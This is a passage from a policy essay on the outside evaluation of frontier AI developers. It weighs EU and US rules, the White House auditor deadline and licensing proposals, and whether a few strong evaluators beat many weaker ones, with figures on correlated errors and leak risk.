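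The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that many developers had signed by early 2026, although Meta and Chinese companies had not. The duty to use outside evaluators applies only when developers can find qualified ones, so developers can cite the shortage of evaluators as a reason to have no outside check. A public list of available evaluators would make that exception harder to abuse.

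The White House timetable is the most urgent. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, four weeks later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Companies in a hurry are likely to choose auditors they already know or large consulting firms that can supply staff quickly. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before they know what to check against.

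Congress could also concentrate the power to license evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. The draft bill that would make CAISI the main licensor would also override some state laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A national licence could spare evaluators from meeting several sets of state rules. But if the one licensing body set a poor standard or gave in to political pressure, every licensed evaluator would be affected.

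### The case for a few strong evaluators

There may be too few skilled people to staff many evaluation organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable models. Dividing them among dozens of these organisations could leave none with enough staff to examine a large developer properly.

Two weak evaluators can also be worse than one strong one. If two evaluators each miss 10% of faults, and their errors have the illustrative correlation of 0.28 used earlier, about 3.5% of faults get past both. A single evaluator that misses 3% does better and needs only one set of staff and one agreement with the developer.

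Secrecy is another reason to keep the number of evaluators small, because every organisation that receives a developer's secrets is another place someone could steal them from. If each evaluator had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two evaluators and 18% with ten.

A small group of assessors could agree on common standards more easily. The Frontier Model Forum points out that assessors currently design and analyse their studies differently, which makes results hard to compare. A company would also have fewer places to look for a lenient auditor. A large evaluator with many clients has a reputation to protect and depends less on any one of them. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets can have better incentives for this reason, even when the companies they inspect hire them.

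These arguments make a good case against giving dozens of small evaluators access to every secret, but a much weaker case for having only one evaluator for each risk. In the same example, adding a second evaluator that also misses 3% of faults would reduce the share missed by both to about 0.9%. The second evaluator needs to be good, but each one after it adds less protection while still increasing the risk of a leak.

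Size and reputation did not keep Andersen honest. Enron paid it $52 million, less than 1% of Andersen's revenue of about $9 billion, but the account mattered far more to the partners who ran it. A large AI evaluator could have the same problem if the team assigned to one developer depends on keeping that client.

Having few inspectors also doesn't prevent shopping. Banks shopped for ratings when there were only three large rating agencies. Random assignment would prevent it more directly, however many evaluators there were. Having only one evaluator would also prevent it, but would leave nobody to notice that evaluator's mistakes.

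Evaluators can follow common standards for access, security and reporting without all using the same tests. A developer could also let a second team study sensitive records on its premises instead of sending out another copy. This would reduce the risk of theft, but not the risk that someone discloses what the records contain. Neither measure would increase the number of skilled staff, so regulators might have to require more than one evaluator only for the risks that could do the most harm at first, and accept a single evaluator for the others while new teams train.

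A regulator also has to be able to punish a bad evaluator. METR works with at least four large developers, so withdrawing its licence under a future law would disrupt oversight at all of them. The regulator might hesitate to act, even with good grounds. If each risk had a second qualified evaluator, the regulator could suspend the first without leaving the risk unchecked.
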